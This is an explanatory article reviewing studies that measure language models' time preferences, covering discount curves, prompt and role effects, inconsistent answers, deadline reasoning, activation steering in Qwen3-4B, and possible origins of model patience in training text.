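Researchers have begun to measure language models' time preferences with the kinds of questions psychologists ask people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and found the later sum at which each model was indifferent. A hyperbola closely fits the resulting discount curve for GPT-4o, and hyperbolic curves fit larger models better than smaller ones. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how much weight the future gets. A hyperbola with k = 0.2 per day gives a reward one year away a weight of just over 1%, while an exponential curve at 5% a year gives it 95%.

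Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. They report values of k below 0.005, three to eight times lower than in a human comparison group. The differences look like this for a payment of $100 in 30 days:

| Who is choosing | Value today |
|---|---|
| Human comparison group, k = 0.013 per day | $72 |
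| A model with k = 0.005 | $87 |
| A model eight times more patient than the human group | $95 |
| A saver who earns 5% a year | $99.60 |

When asked to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

The role described in the prompt matters too. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first row in which it would choose the later payment. The researchers then told each model to be oriented towards the future or the present and compared the discount factors its answers implied.

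Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, came close to the largest possible change, from 0.62 to 0.95. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to think of the future. Whether the prompt placed the models in Iran, Europe or the United States did not affect any model's patience.

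Designers may care about whether an assistant can apply its user's time preference, rather than about the assistant's own. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose for a user between $100 now and a later payment, and calculates the interest rate that best fits their choices. It also tests whether models can follow a rate the user specifies. If the user asks for 5% a year, continuously compounded, the model should choose a payment in one year over $100 now once that payment exceeds about $105.13. A model that does this reliably is useful whatever rate it would apply without instructions.

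### When the answers don't add up

A model's answers can also yield a fitted discount rate even when they make no sense as a preference. Someone with a normal time preference becomes more willing to wait as the later payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both, with stakes of about $25, $55 and $85, and most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. *Utility Engineering* excluded models without consistent discount curves from its main analysis, so those results describe only the remaining models.

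Consistent answers aren't enough to show that a model has a time preference. In tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the context, while one of the Llama models gave scattered answers to the same question. Grok-3's consistency could reflect a firm preference, but it could equally reflect a habit of picking a particular row number. The wording "20 cents that you receive in 4 weeks" also leaves it unclear whether the money is guaranteed, so an impatient answer could express a belief about the risk of not being paid.

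Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and specified when the results would be judged. When that date was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. The order of the options largely determined its choice, and the size of the later payment had almost no effect.

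Among the 30 models compared, only frontier models available through paid interfaces chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller models in that group relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. Without a deadline, however, Qwen3-4B's preference was stable when the researchers swapped the options. A model can thus give steady answers to one kind of question about time and nearly arbitrary answers to another.

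### Steering the choice from inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce these choices. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, estimated how much each component contributed to the answer, and copied activity from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. The methods identified the same region, layers 17 to 35, with a particularly important component at layer 24. The model's choice became clearly readable only at the markers between the user's question and the model's reply.

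They could then shift the model's choice by adding a fixed pattern of activity while it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the model focused less on urgent problems and more on broader strategy. Stronger interventions made the text worse.

This is evidence that something in these layers affects choices about time, but it is far from showing that the model stores a discount rate. The classifiers worked best at layer 26, where they were 99.2% accurate, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. A layer where a preference can be read therefore isn't necessarily one where changing the activity will change the choice. The same layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, which has nothing to do with patience. The study covers one small model and mostly one type of financial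 choice.

### Where a language model's patience could come from

The discount factor used in training is unlikely to be the source of a language model's time preference. Developers usually train language models without discounting (γ = 1), and a lower γ would discount rewards by the token rather than by the day. The discounted training that Ayoub and colleagues used didn't reward a model for preferring $100 today to $110 next month, because a delay mentioned in a prompt doesn't postpone the model's reward.

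A model's time preference more likely comes from the text it learns from than from the training discount. That text includes people's impatient choices, advice to save, and textbook calculations of interest. Further training on human ratings may favour prudent advice, and the prompt can then influence whose choices the model imitates. This would explain why the same model gives different discount factors for a finance minister and a disaster victim. Learning from human text would also fit the hyperbolic discount curves in *Utility Engineering*, which resemble those of people.

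The models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study were several times more patient than the human group, so simple imitation of people in experiments doesn't explain their choices. They weren't just calculating interest either, since valuing $100 in 30 days at even $95 today implies a rate far above what a bank would pay. They may combine text about how people choose with text about interest, but tests on finished models can't show this. To find the source, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts, or with different discount factors, and give them all the same choices.
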